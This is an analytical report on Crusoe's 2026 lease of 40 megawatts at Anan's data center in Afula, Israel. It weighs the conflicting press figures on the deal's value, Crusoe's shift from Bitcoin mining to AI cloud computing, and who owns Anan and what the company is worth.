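# Crusoe's 40-megawatt lease at Anan's data center in Afula, Israel

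## What did Crusoe and Anan agree in April 2026?

In April 2026 Crusoe, an American company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence, leased about 40 megawatts of capacity at a data center in Afula, in northern Israel's Jezreel Valley. It was Crusoe's first data center lease in Israel. The landlord is Anan, an Israeli company whose founders include the singer Omer Adam, the real estate developer Maor Melul and the investor Nessim Sariel-Gaon. Anan was still building the data center when the lease became public.

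The contract is not public. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a handful of press articles. The fullest is *Huge Crusoe Afula deal boosts Israel's data centers sector*, which the Israeli business daily Globes published on 28 April. Its reporters spoke to people on both sides, but the parties refused to comment on the numbers. The press agrees on the 40 megawatts, but the published values of the deal range from "hundreds of millions of dollars" to $3 billion. Knowing who pays whom for what explains much of that difference, so we describe the parts of such a deal first.

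### What a data center tenant rents

Under a data center lease, the owner supplies the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. At Afula, Anan will probably operate the electrical and cooling plant, and Crusoe will run the computers. Globes calls the deal a lease and expects Crusoe to buy the processors. Ynetnews' *Israel's new gold rush*, a June 2026 survey of the Israeli industry, says Crusoe will operate a supercomputer inside Anan's building. The Jerusalem Post's wording is less clear. It wrote that Anan will "establish and operate" a server farm (the Israeli press's usual term for a data center) for Crusoe, which could be read to mean that Anan will run the computers too.

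That is still much more than a warehouse landlord does. Shelly Landsmann, a former chief executive of Microsoft Israel and a founding partner of the data center company NED, told Ynetnews that real estate developers do not yet understand the work of running the electromechanical systems, or the penalties they will owe under their contracts. The penalties exist because a tenant earns nothing from its processors while the power is off. Landsmann competes with those developers, so her criticism should be discounted somewhat, but her point about the contracts is straightforward. No one has reported what Anan owes Crusoe if the Afula site goes down.

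Most of the processors in an AI data center are GPUs, or graphics processing units. Engineers first designed them to draw images on a screen, which requires many small calculations at the same time. AI models need huge amounts of the same kind of arithmetic, so companies now train and run most of them on GPUs, mainly those made by the American chipmaker Nvidia.

The lease is measured in megawatts because power is the scarce resource. A megawatt is a million watts, and a data center's capacity in megawatts is the rate at which it can supply electrical energy to its tenants. A site that supplied 40 megawatts continuously for a year would deliver about 350,000 megawatt-hours of energy.

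The lease is measured in megawatts because the grid connection, transformers, backup generators and chillers are all rated in units of power and change slowly. A tenant with 40 megawatts may draw up to that much and use it for whatever machines it likes. Floor area would be a poor measure because two halls of the same size can hold very different amounts of computing. The power that a single rack (the cabinet that holds the servers) consumes has risen by hundreds of percent in recent years, according to Ynetnews. A count of processors would be little better, since each generation of chips draws a different amount of power and a tenant may replace its chips during the lease.

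The press does not specify whether the 40 megawatts must power only Crusoe's computers or their cooling as well. If cooling is included, that capacity would support fewer processors.

### From Anan to Crusoe to a customer

Crusoe is an American neocloud, a company that buys AI processors in bulk, runs them in data centers and rents out the computing. According to Globes, the two largest neoclouds are CoreWeave, also American, and Nebius, a Dutch company with Israeli founders. The "neo" distinguishes them from older cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out all kinds of computing and storage and had large businesses before the AI boom.

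In Afula, Anan leases space to Crusoe, Crusoe fills it with processors, and a customer pays Crusoe for time on them. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) describes this as the normal arrangement for neoclouds in the country and names one exception, the Israeli company SDS, which builds its own data centers, runs the cloud service in them and deals directly with the end clients. Although Crusoe is a tenant in Afula, it builds its own sites and even power plants in the United States.

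The money ultimately comes from Crusoe's customers, whose contracts can be large. In September 2026, Crusoe signed a five-year cloud contract worth around $13 billion with the trading firm Jane Street, according to Reuters' *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026), which cited a Bloomberg story based on people familiar with the matter. The contract averages about $2.6 billion a year. The story doesn't connect it to Afula, and the April coverage names no customer for the site.

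The Jane Street contract shows the risk a neocloud takes. It owes rent for the whole lease, whether or not anyone is using the machines, but its customers may sign for a shorter time. If the Afula lease lasts ten years, the period over which Globes spreads its estimate, a customer on a five-year contract would cover half the term. Crusoe would then have to rent out five-year-old processors for the other half.

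### From the first talks to the second 40 megawatts

The first public sign of the deal was Globes' *US server farm giant Crusoe eyes Israel*, which reported on 14 December 2025 that Crusoe was negotiating to lease sites in Israel. Crusoe was looking mainly at sites of 100 megawatts or more, which would leave room to grow. But the article added that it might begin with co-location, which means renting a smaller area in an existing data center shared with other customers.

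Crusoe initially leased 40 megawatts at Afula, and Anan says it expects the whole site to reach 100. The lease was not for an existing building, and no other tenant is publicly known.

The exact signing date is unclear. The Jerusalem Post reported that the two companies signed "on Sunday", which was 26 April. Globes wrote on Tuesday that Crusoe had leased the space "this week", which is consistent with a Sunday signing because the Israeli working week starts on Sunday. *Anan Afula Data Center*, an entry in the online industry directory Data Center Map, dates the lease to 28 April. The Globes article appeared that day, and the directory may have taken the date from press coverage.

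One remark in Globes suggests that the companies signed some weeks before Sunday, 26 April, and only announced the agreement that day. The speaker, whom Globes does not clearly identify but who is most likely Alon Yariv, the head of Crusoe's Israeli business, says that the parties signed during the war with Iran. People do not usually talk that way about something that happened two days ago. Ynetnews reports that Iranian drones hit an Amazon data center in the Gulf in March, so a signing in March or early April would fit the remark. Ynetnews also writes that Anan "reported" the agreement in April, but does not say when it was signed. However, the same speaker hopes that the situation will improve, so the war may not have felt over at the end of April, and the companies could have signed on Sunday after all. The announcement can safely be dated to the last week of April, but only one newspaper's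 wording supports 26 April as the date of signing.

Two months later, on 28 June 2026, Globes' *Crusoe to invest $10b in data centers in Israel* reported that Crusoe had recently expanded its agreement with Anan by another 40 megawatts, doubling it to 80. The article also covers new leases with a second landlord, Mega DC, for 67.6 megawatts at two other sites. The second 40 megawatts is in addition to the April lease, because all the leases together come to 147.6 megawatts and Globes gives Crusoe's expected total in Israel as about 150.

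The article does not specify where Anan will provide the extra capacity. Anan is building two data centers, one in Afula and one at Tzora, near Beit Shemesh. Afula is much more likely, because Tzora is a protected complex for security customers and because Globes had already described Afula in April as a project that had grown from 40 to 80 megawatts.

### Which terms are public

Both companies issued statements. In the versions The Jerusalem Post printed, Anan welcomes Crusoe as "a long-term strategic partner" and describes the agreement as the first step toward a global AI infrastructure platform run from Israel. Crusoe calls Anan "our leading local partner". Neither gives a price, a lease length or an opening date. The only figure the newspaper attributes directly to Anan is the 100 megawatts planned for the whole site.

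Expansion is the best documented of the other terms, but the reports differ on whether Crusoe has a right to it. The Jerusalem Post article with the companies' statements mentions "plans to expand capacity", while another article in The Jerusalem Post describes an initial 40 megawatts with an option for significant expansion. Unlike a plan, an option gives the tenant a contractual right to expand on terms already agreed, and the landlord must usually keep the capacity free until the option lapses. The June extension would fit an option that Crusoe exercised within weeks, but Globes writes only that the company expanded the agreement, which could equally mean a new negotiation.

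Crusoe had made a similar deal before. Crusoe (2025) announced a contract for a 12-megawatt facility in Norway, expandable to 52 megawatts, to host its cloud service in Europe. Its partner there was Polar, which belongs to Sariel-Gaon's Lian Group. Starting small with room to expand lets a neocloud wait for customers before it commits to the rest. An option to expand at Afula is therefore plausible, whatever its exact terms.

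Press reports call the lease "long-term" but give little more detail about its length. Globes wrote that Crusoe has committed to investing billions of dollars in the facility "over the next decade", and its cost estimate covers ten years, but it does not state that the lease lasts that long. Its June article spreads Crusoe's whole Israeli investment over 10 to 15 years. A lease of about that length seems a fair guess.

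There is even less information about the opening date. The second of the two Jerusalem Post articles describes crews working around the clock in Afula, six days a week, and Data Center Map lists the site as under construction. A deadline can only be inferred. In June, Globes expected Crusoe to have its 150 megawatts in Israel within two years. That total requires all 80 megawatts from Anan, so Anan's full share would have to be ready by about the middle of 2028. The first 40 megawatts could be ready much sooner.

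The rent is also undisclosed, as are the size and price of any option and who bears the cost if the building is late. Mega DC's parent company, Mega Or, is publicly traded and discloses more about its deals. When it agreed to build 80 megawatts for Nebius, it told investors that construction would cost about $880 million, CTech's *Nebius signs major Israel data center deal* reported. For the leases with Crusoe, Mega DC reported the delivery quarter for each stage and the revenue it expected, and left out only the tenant's name. The press had no comparable disclosures for Anan.

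### Hundreds of millions, one billion or three billion dollars

Reports differ on the value of the deal. The Jerusalem Post article that mentions the option puts the agreement's expected value at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Ynetnews gives the same figure. The other Jerusalem Post article calls it a "$1 billion deal". Globes gives an estimate that Crusoe's investment could reach $3 billion within a decade.

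The lowest and highest figures are compatible. The lowest, "hundreds of millions", is the rent Anan would collect, which Globes puts at about $60 million a year, or $600 million over ten years. The highest, $3 billion, is everything Crusoe would spend to run the site over that period. More than half would go to Nvidia for processors, and the rest would cover rent and electricity.

The rent is an estimate, and Globes does not identify who made it. It can be roughly checked against figures from Mega DC, a landlord that expects revenue of $85 million a year from the 67.6 megawatts at its two sites, according to Globes' account of the company's own report. That is about $1.26 million per megawatt. At that rate, 40 megawatts would bring in about $50 million a year, or $500 million over ten years. This is the same order of magnitude as the estimated rent, though the two contracts may differ in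 what the rent includes.

The $1 billion figure doesn't fit the others, because Anan would need almost 17 years to collect that much at $60 million a year. The most likely explanation is a mix-up between the value of the deal and the value of the company. The Jerusalem Post article with the lower figure for the deal also says that the deal values Anan at "over one billion dollars". Globes puts Anan's valuation at about NIS 3 billion, which is about $1 billion at roughly three shekels to the dollar.

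But the $1 billion figure may have a legitimate basis. If Anan buys the electricity and bills Crusoe for it, payments under the contract would total about $1.3 billion over ten years on Globes' estimates. The figure may instead include the expansion. With 80 megawatts at the same rate, Anan's total rent would pass $1 billion in the ninth year. Counting optional additions can greatly increase a lease's stated value. For an American lease from the following month, the developer Hut 8 valued its contract for a Texas site at $9.8 billion over 15 years, and at $25.1 billion if the tenant takes up all three five-year extensions, according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). Hut 8 published the assumption behind each number, but the Jerusalem Post gives no basis for its $1 billion figure, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

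The best available figure for Crusoe's agreement with Anan is "hundreds of millions of dollars". Crusoe's spending in Afula may also include processors, but it would buy those from another company. Crusoe could buy fewer processors than Globes expects, buy them later, or move them to another site, and would presumably still owe Anan the rent.

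## Who is Crusoe, and why did it come to Israel?

Chase Lochmiller and Cully Cavness founded Crusoe in Denver in 2018, so a ten-year lease would last longer than the company has existed. Crusoe's first business was mining Bitcoin at oil wells.

### From gas flares to AI

Drilling for oil also brings up natural gas. The gas is hard to capture and expensive to transport, so oil companies often burn it at the well, which is called flaring. Lochmiller, a former quantitative trader, and Cavness, who had worked in energy development and finance, were high school classmates. On a hiking trip in 2017, they decided to start a company that would use such stranded energy for computing, according to *Crusoe*, a profile by Segal, Anderson and Aggarawal (2025) for the research publisher Contrary. Crusoe turned the gas into electricity at the well and used it to power containers full of computers. Bitcoin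 mining suited these sites because it needs little besides electricity and an internet connection.

In 2022 Crusoe installed a few GPUs at a remote site in Montana and began renting them out as Crusoe Cloud. That year it also bought an electrical equipment manufacturer, which gave it a factory for modular data centers. Late in 2023 it borrowed $200 million to buy Nvidia chips. In March 2025 it announced the sale of its entire mining business, including 135 employees, to the Bitcoin company NYDIG. Segal and colleagues write that flare gas had supplied 87% of Crusoe's energy at the peak in 2024, so the company gave up most of what it had been running a year earlier.

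### Building campuses for other companies

Crusoe now has two businesses. In the first, it develops large data center campuses for technology companies, which bring their own chips. The best known, in Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, the $500 billion data center program backed by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

Construction at Abilene began in June 2024. Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), a law firm that worked on the project, described the first phase as two data centers of 100 megawatts each, out of a planned 1,200 megawatts. The second phase adds six buildings, for a total of eight. Crusoe is financing the campus through a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Husch Blackwell, another of its law firms. Oracle leases the campus and supplies the processors, and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe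 says OpenAI trained its Astra model there (Dina, 2026, *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation*).

In March 2026 Crusoe announced another 900 megawatts in Abilene, this time for Microsoft. It had planned the expansion for OpenAI and Oracle, but they pulled out. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) projects that the two new buildings will supply 672 megawatts to Microsoft's chips by late 2027, at a capital cost of $25.5 billion. The 672 megawatts cover only the computers, which probably explains most of the difference from the announced 900.

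Crusoe (2026) announced in June that it had contracts for 4.9 gigawatts across its two businesses. Its "pipeline" of more than 40 gigawatts is much less certain, because it includes sites that have no tenant yet. The 40 megawatts in Afula equal less than 1% of the contracted total.

On 9 June, the day of that announcement, Crusoe also said that it had paused its work on a 1.8-gigawatt campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, "at the request of our customer", according to Bloomberg Law's *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site* (2026). Crusoe had announced the campus with the energy company Tallgrass in July 2025. The 4.9 gigawatts do not include the Wyoming campus.

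The next day the utility Black Hills confirmed that Crusoe was out of the project it had described as "paused," and Tallgrass said that Crusoe had left months before any public announcement, according to Kearl's *Jade Without the Builder*, an analysis for the energy research firm Enverus. Collins (2026), in *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*, wrote that Crusoe had failed to win customers, including Google. Wirebyte's *Crusoe pauses Wyoming data center project amid customer concerns*, a weak source, gives the only more detailed explanation, which is that Google and other prospective customers worried about the cost and the construction time.

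The site does not seem to have lacked demand. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center* (2026), Black Hills plans to continue with an undisclosed customer, which has paid more than $200 million in refundable contributions to help secure generating equipment. If this is the same customer that asked Crusoe to pause, which nobody has confirmed, it wanted the campus but not Crusoe as the developer.

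Crusoe isn't the developer in Afula, so construction delays would affect Anan first. But if customers were scarce, Crusoe would find it harder to leave than in Wyoming, because it has signed a lease in Afula, whereas it could leave Wyoming before the campus was built.

### Running a cloud in rented buildings

For its second business, the cloud service, Crusoe buys the chips itself and often puts them in other companies' buildings. In December 2023 it took 33 megawatts in atNorth's data center in Iceland. It later added 24, for a total of 57, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe expands AI cloud capacity to 57MW at atNorth’s Iceland data center*.

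The Norwegian lease from Polar followed in June 2025. Globes wrote that Crusoe had leased "several dozen megawatts" there, but the contract was for 12, according to *Crusoe to Lease Polar Facility in Norway for AI Cloud* (Oladimeji, 2025). The Globes figure may have referred to the 52 megawatts to which the site could grow.

Afula belongs with Iceland and Norway, although at first sight a new AI data center for Crusoe looks more like Abilene.

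| Site | Capacity | Who provides the building | Who provides the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first eight buildings | 1,200 MW | Crusoe and its investment partners | Oracle |
| Abilene, expansion | 900 MW | Crusoe, as developer | Microsoft |
| Iceland | 57 MW | atNorth | Crusoe |
| Norway | 12 MW | Polar | Crusoe |
| Afula, April 2026 lease | 40 MW | Anan | Crusoe |

Crusoe and its partners had to raise the money for the buildings in Abilene, where Oracle and Microsoft pay for the equipment inside. In Afula, Anan must finance the construction, and Crusoe must raise the money for the chips.

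The chips probably cost more than the building. The $15 billion venture for the first eight buildings in Abilene works out to $12.5 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's $25.5 billion figure for the Microsoft expansion works out to about $28 million per megawatt across the full 900 megawatts. Epoch AI's figure presumably includes the chips and the venture's does not, so the chips would cost somewhat more than the building. This is a rough comparison of two different projects, but it fits Globes' estimate that processors will make up more than half of Crusoe's spending in Afula.

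The two businesses also earn their money differently. The Abilene lease runs for 15 years, according to *Crusoe*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. For cloud customers, Sacra lists on-demand prices of $2 to $3 per GPU per hour and discounted reservations of six months to three years. At $2.20 an hour, 100 Nvidia H100 chips bring in about $1.93 million a year if customers pay for every hour.

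Those prices can fall a long way. Sacra writes that H100s rented for as much as $8 an hour on the spot market in early 2023, when they were scarce. A company that had bought chips expecting that price to last would have been in financial trouble. Oracle bears the risk of falling prices in Abilene, while Crusoe bears it in Afula, except where a customer has signed a long contract at a fixed price.

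Lochmiller does see a place for smaller sites. Running a finished model for users, called inference, takes far fewer chips than training one, and he told the Wall Street Journal that a campus like Abilene can be overkill for it, Dina reports. For smaller sites, Crusoe mainly offers Spark, a modular data center that it builds in a factory and trucks to wherever there is spare power. A 40-megawatt hall in Afula could also run inference, though Crusoe has not said it plans to use the site that way.

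### What Crusoe is worth, earns and owes

Crusoe's valuation has roughly tripled since it signed with Anan. Investors valued the company at $2.8 billion in December 2024, when it raised $600 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI-focused data center startup Crusoe raises $600M at $2.8B valuation* (2024). Its next round, whose initial closing was announced in October 2025, valued it at $10 billion (Crusoe, 2025), the figure Globes gave in April 2026. On 17 September 2026 Crusoe announced the initial closing of a $3.9 billion round at a valuation of $30.9 billion, including the new money.

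Nvidia, Crusoe's main chip supplier, invested in the latest round, as it had in earlier ones, and some of that money may return to it as chip orders. Crusoe has also met Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley about a stock market listing, according to an Axios report that HedgeCo.Net's *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* (2026) cites.

Crusoe's revenue is much smaller and less certain. Sacra estimates $276 million for 2024. The Logic's *Crusoe seeks US$1B at US$10B valuation for more data centres* cites a report in The Information that gives $250 million for 2024 and company projections of $500 million for 2025 and $2.2 billion for 2026. In December 2025, a source told ION Analytics, a financial news service, that revenue for the year would be about $500 million. Crusoe is privately held and has not published results for 2024 or 2025.

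Crusoe's $30.9 billion valuation is about 14 times its projected 2026 revenue, presumably because investors are counting on its contracts. Dina writes that Crusoe reports more than $140 billion in total contracted value. If those contracts lasted 15 years on average, like the Abilene lease, they would bring in a little over $9 billion a year. The actual average is unknown, and much of the money depends on buildings that have not been built yet.

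Crusoe's total debt is also not public. The largest known loan is $9.6 billion from JPMorgan for Abilene. That loan and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl account for nearly all of the $15 billion venture. Lenders to a project like this usually rely on the tenant's rent for repayment, and Oracle's rent should cover the repayments if the campus works as planned. Sacra also lists three credit facilities for the company itself, from Brookfield, Upper90 and Victory Park Capital, with a combined limit of $1.15 billion. The amount Crusoe has drawn from them is not public.

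Crusoe can afford the rent in Afula, which Globes estimates at $60 million a year. That is about an eighth of the company's expected revenue for 2025, and a much smaller share of what it projected for 2026. The chips will be harder to pay for, as Globes estimates that they will cost at least $1.75 billion. Paying for them out of the September round would use up almost half of it on a site that is tiny by Crusoe's standards. Crusoe will more likely borrow much of the money, as it did for its Nvidia chips in 2023.

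Globes calls Crusoe one of the biggest American neoclouds, which is fair. Sacra ranks it second by money raised, behind CoreWeave and ahead of Lambda. The Globes article also calls Crusoe one of the five biggest cloud companies in the US, which is wrong. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave all have far larger cloud businesses. According to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* (2026), CoreWeave had revenue of $5.13 billion in 2025. That is about ten times what Crusoe expected for the same year.

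### Two routes to Afula

Crusoe was already renting from Polar in Norway when it wanted to open in Israel, and Globes writes that this is how it came to Anan. Polar belongs to the Lian Group of Nessim-Sariel Gaon, who co-founded Anan. Polar's history resembles Crusoe's. It started with Bitcoin mining in Scandinavia, converted many of its sites to AI, and has built more than 150 megawatts in Europe, The Jerusalem Post reports.

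Crusoe established its presence in Israel by buying the Israeli startup Atero. Crusoe (2025) announced the purchase in August 2025, two months after the Norwegian lease, and said it would give the company an office in Tel Aviv, its first in the Middle East. Alon Yariv and Omer Landau had founded Atero 13 months earlier. It had 25 employees and had raised $12 million, according to CTech's *Rising AI unicorn Crusoe buys one-year-old Israeli startup Atero in $150M deal*. Crusoe did not disclose the price, which CTech estimates at about $150 million in cash and stock, and Globes at $150 million to $200 million.

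Atero's software manages the memory of GPUs. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which must be in a GPU's memory before the GPU can work with them. While the model writes an answer, it also stores intermediate results for all the text so far in the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them for every new word. A GPU's memory is limited, and if the weights or the cache are somewhere else, the processor has to wait for them or repeat the work.

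The software moves weights and caches around a cluster of GPUs so that each processor has what it needs, according to TBPN Digest's *Crusoe acquires stealth AI inference startup Atapar to dominate GPU memory optimization* (2025), a summary of an interview with Lochmiller and Yariv that gets Atero's name wrong. If a GPU costs $2.20 an hour and produces a million tokens, or fragments of words, in that time, doubling its output through better use of memory would cut the cost per million to $1.10. This is especially useful in a building with a fixed supply of power, because Crusoe can't simply add more chips.

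It is unclear how much Atero's software achieves in practice. Crusoe sells an inference service with a KV cache technology called MemoryAlloy, and claims up to five times the output of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. That figure is the best result on benchmarks that Crusoe selected. Sacra repeats it and says Crusoe bought Atero to support these services, but does not say how much of MemoryAlloy came from Atero.

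Through the acquisition, Crusoe also gained Yariv, who has worked since then to bring its data centers to Israel, Globes reports. Yariv, who was 29 when the lease became public, runs Crusoe's Israeli operations and is its vice president for global business development. He was born in Afula, and his grandfather was one of the city's founders, but Globes reports that sentiment was not the only reason for choosing the city.

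### Yariv's reasons for choosing Israel

Yariv told Globes that electricity in Israel is reasonably priced and that the Jezreel Valley is neither too cold nor too hot for GPUs. He also wants Israel to export AI computing, and more Israeli companies to buy their computing in Israel.

The claim about electricity is doubtful. Globes estimates that Crusoe will spend about $70 million a year on power in Afula. If the site drew its full 40 megawatts all year, the price would be 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. If cooling added 30% to that consumption, the price would be about 15 cents. If the computers were often idle, it would be more than 20 cents. American industrial customers have paid an average of roughly 8 or 9 cents in recent years. The gap is wide, though the comparison is only approximate because the $70 million is an anonymous estimate and not a tariff.

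Yariv did not say what "reasonable" was relative to, so he may have been comparing Israel with more expensive countries. He conceded that the strong shekel had raised the price. He wants the state to subsidize electricity for exported computing or let companies pay for it in dollars.

Still, electricity would account for only about $700 million of the $3 billion total over ten years, or slightly less than a quarter. Halving the price of power would save Crusoe around 12% of the total. That is a lot of money, but leaving expensive chips idle for lack of a grid connection would cost more, so a company in a hurry may accept a high price for power it can get soon.

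The argument about temperature is weaker, because the Jezreel Valley's climate is hardly a reason to choose Afula over Norway. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which is cheapest to remove where the outside air is cool. Summer afternoons in the valley are usually above 30°C, so the chillers will have to run hard for several months a year, adding to the cooling bill. Cold is not much of a problem for a data center, and Crusoe has 57 megawatts in Iceland. Heat doesn't rule a site out either, since Crusoe's largest campus is in Texas, where summers are at least as hot.

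The case for a local AI industry depends on customers, and Crusoe had named none for Afula by April. But it had already gained engineers from the industry. When Crusoe bought Atero, Lochmiller mentioned access to Israel's workforce as well as new customers. There was also an opening in the market. In December 2025, Globes wrote that Crusoe would be Nebius's first serious competitor in Israel.

Permits may have played a part, though Yariv did not mention them. Before the lease, Crusoe's representatives met Evyatar Peretz, the deputy accountant general at Israel's Finance Ministry, and urged the government to ease the licensing of data centers and their power plants. By then the ministry had proposed a faster process, but only for data centers of at least 100 megawatts in two areas, one of them Yokne'am and the Jezreel Valley. Crusoe's 40 megawatts alone would have been too small, but the 100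 megawatts Anan plans for the whole Afula site would just reach the threshold.

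## Who owns Anan, and what is the company worth?

When Crusoe became its tenant, Anan was about five years old and had not opened a data center. Only one of its main owners had run data centers before.

### A singer, two developers and a Swiss investor

PAI, singer Omer Adam's family company, and Europe-Israel, the real estate company of brothers Maor and Snir Melul, together held more than half of Anan's shares in October 2024, according to Globes' *Mizrahi Tefahot lends Omer Adam's server farm co NIS 410m*. Lian Group, the investment firm Sariel-Gaon founded with Fiorenzo Manganiello, held over 40%.

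Adam and Maor Melul are close friends who have spent more than a decade buying, renovating and renting out buildings. In 2024 Globes valued their group's properties, which included shopping malls in Eilat and Afula, at over NIS 1.5 billion. Besides lending Anan his famous name, Adam personally negotiated its sale of shares to an American investor in 2025, according to Globes' *US fund buying Anan Data Centers stake at NIS 1b valuation*.

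Sariel-Gaon brings the technical experience. He studied mathematics at Berkeley and got into data centers by investing in a cryptocurrency mine. He owns Polar, Crusoe's landlord in Norway. He met Adam and Melul in Dubai in 2020, while looking for a place to stay on Shabbat. *ANAN DATA CENTER*, a page on the website of the Meluls' company, Europe Israel, also dates the brothers' interest in data centers to 2020.

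In May 2021 the partners agreed to invest NIS 400 million, then about $122 million, in an underground data center on land they had bought in Afula (Hazani, 2021, *Singer Omer Adam Partnering With Europe-Israel Group and Swiss Fund Lian Group*). They expected to start building that year and finish in less than five years, according to TechRound. Almost five years later, when Crusoe signed, the Afula site was still under construction and Anan had put another project first.

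### A loan without a tenant

That project is near Kibbutz Tzora and the city of Beit Shemesh, where Anan leased land in about 2022. Globes reports that it moved faster than Afula because it was closer to power infrastructure. Anan planned to build 13 meters below ground and eventually reach 32 megawatts. The first stage was to have 16 megawatts, with 10 for servers and 6 for cooling and other equipment. If the second stage has the same split, only 20 of the 32 megawatts will power servers.

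In October 2024, Mizrahi Tefahot, an Israeli bank, agreed to lend Anan NIS 410 million for Tzora. Banks that finance Israeli data centers usually want a main customer and personal guarantees from the owners, and these demands had driven other real estate companies out of the business. Mizrahi Tefahot asked for neither, possibly because several banks had reportedly competed to make the loan.

The loan and NIS 150 million from the owners would have covered the expected cost of NIS 550 million. A year later, Globes put the cost at more than NIS 1 billion, the loan at NIS 420 million and the owners' contribution at NIS 200 million, which left a gap of at least NIS 380 million. The reason for the increase is unclear, though the first estimate may have covered only the first 16 megawatts. Excavation had begun by then, but no tenant was publicly known. In April 2026 Globes still didn't name the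 site's security customers.

### Four valuations in less than two years

Reported values of Anan have risen about tenfold in dollars since the Tzora loan.

| Date | Reported value | Converted at the time's exchange rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | NIS 550–600 million | about $150 million | Press estimate |
| November 2025 | NIS 1 billion | $306 million | Sale of a 20% stake |
| April 2026 | NIS 3 billion | about $1 billion | Press estimate |
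| June 2026 | $1.6 billion | about NIS 4.6 billion | Investment agreement |

Battery Global Advisors (BGA), a Boston firm that manages about $4 billion, bought a 20% stake in Anan in November 2025. Data Center Map mistakenly lists the price of the stake as $306 million, which is the value of the whole company. Globes valued Anan at NIS 1 billion, or about $306 million at the exchange rate of the time, about 3.27 shekels to the dollar. The Jerusalem Post gives roughly the same valuation, but it relies on Globes. The stake would have cost about NIS 200 million, or $61 million. A price of $306 million for the stake would have valued Anan at $1.5 billion, close to its value the following June.

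Globes expected the money to pay for land and construction, which suggests that Anan issued new shares. In that case the Adam and Melul companies' combined stake would have fallen from just over 50% to just over 40%, and Lian's from just over 40% to just over 32%. But in April and June 2026 Globes still named only Adam, Melul and Sariel-Gaon as owners, so it's unclear what BGA holds today.

The NIS 3 billion figure from April has a weaker basis. Globes and The Jerusalem Post both attributed Anan's new value to the Crusoe deal, but Crusoe was renting space, and nobody has reported that it bought shares.

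When an investor buys shares in a company, dividing the price by the fraction bought gives a value for the whole company. For example, Globes' *Livnat family sells server farm stake* reported that the American firm Berkshire Partners was buying 49% of MedOne, a long-established Israeli data center operator, for an estimated NIS 730 million, which values MedOne at nearly NIS 1.5 billion. Valuing a company from a lease is harder, because someone has to estimate the future rent, subtract the costs and decide what the rest of the company is worth, and two competent people can get very different answers. The NIS 3 billion figure is therefore a press estimate. It may have come from talks with investors that were already under way, but neither newspaper gives a source for it.

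The June figure is better because it probably reflects what an investor agreed to pay. Leumi Partners, the investment arm of Bank Leumi, had just signed an agreement to invest in Anan when Gilad (2026) reported in the Hebrew edition of Globes that the company's value had jumped to $1.6 billion. The shekel amount in the table uses the late May rate of 2.859 shekels to the dollar from Globes' *Shekel gains sharply despite interest rate cut*.

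Gilad also wrote that the $1.6 billion was four times the value attributed to Anan at the start of the year. That implies $400 million, which doesn't match the BGA deal. Globes' *Shekel set to continue strengthening* reported that the shekel had gained over 8% against the dollar between January and May, so NIS 1 billion was worth about $320 million in January, and the increase was fivefold. The NIS 1 billion may have been Anan's value before BGA invested. A 20% stake would then have cost NIS 250 million and brought the total to NIS 1.25 billion, or just under $400 million. Alternatively, "four times" may be loose rounding.

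The newest figure, from Gilad's November 2026 profile of Adam's business empire, is $1.2 billion, a quarter less than June's $1.6 billion. Gilad wrote that Anan had "soared" to that value, so he apparently wasn't describing a fall, and the number may be an older or more cautious estimate. Until someone explains the difference, $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion is a reasonable range.

### What a signed tenant adds

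A lease can make an unfinished building much more valuable, though it doesn't set a price for the company that owns it. Before the lease, buyers of Anan's shares had to guess whether the Afula site would find a tenant, when, and at what rent. The contract now settles much of that. Owners elsewhere count such contracts as future income. When the neocloud Nscale leased a 234-megawatt campus in Texas for ten years, the landlord's law firm, Davis Polk, described the lease as about $2 billion of contracted revenue in *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale*.

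Anan can also borrow against the lease. If a bank wanted the rent to exceed the yearly loan payments by 30%, Globes' estimate of $60 million a year in rent would support payments of about $46 million. At 7% interest, that would repay a ten-year loan of about $325 million. Globes cites market estimates of $850 million for building about 100 megawatts in Afula, so Crusoe's first 40 would cost roughly $340 million. Anan could borrow nearly all of that, if we ignore the cost of running the building. Without such loans, the owners would have to sell far more of the company, because BGA's $61 million would pay for only about 7% of the Afula complex.

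All of this depends on the tenant's ability to pay. The Israeli investment firm Meitav has invested in EdgeConneX, an American company that runs more than 90 data centers for the biggest cloud and AI companies. Explaining that investment, Meitav told Ariel (2026), also in the Hebrew edition of Globes, that contracts with the largest companies give it the confidence to do a deal. Crusoe has much less revenue than those companies and needs to keep raising money for chips, so a careful lender would value its promise of ten years' rent below the same promise from Microsoft.

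The April lease alone can't explain a value of NIS 3 billion. Investors discount future rent because money received later is worth less today. At a discount rate of 8% a year, ten years of rent at $60 million would be worth about $400 million when Crusoe moves in. Subtracting the $340 million for construction would leave Anan about $60 million, before running costs. If building in Afula costs nearly $12 million per megawatt, as Globes reports for Mega DC's two sites, the discounted rent would not cover construction.

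The building will still be there after ten years. If a tenant paid the same rent forever, which is a very generous assumption, the building would be worth $750 million at the same discount rate, and Anan's gain would be about $410 million. That is still well short of the roughly $700 million by which Anan's reported value rose between November and April.

Some of the rise probably had little to do with Anan. Shares in Mega Or, Mega DC's parent company, rose 620% in three years, according to Globes' *Israeli institutions invest $1b in data centers co EdgeConneX*. Investors were paying more for companies connected with data centers, and private companies' valuations tend to follow those of their listed competitors. The rest of the rise must come from data centers that Anan hadn't yet built or leased.
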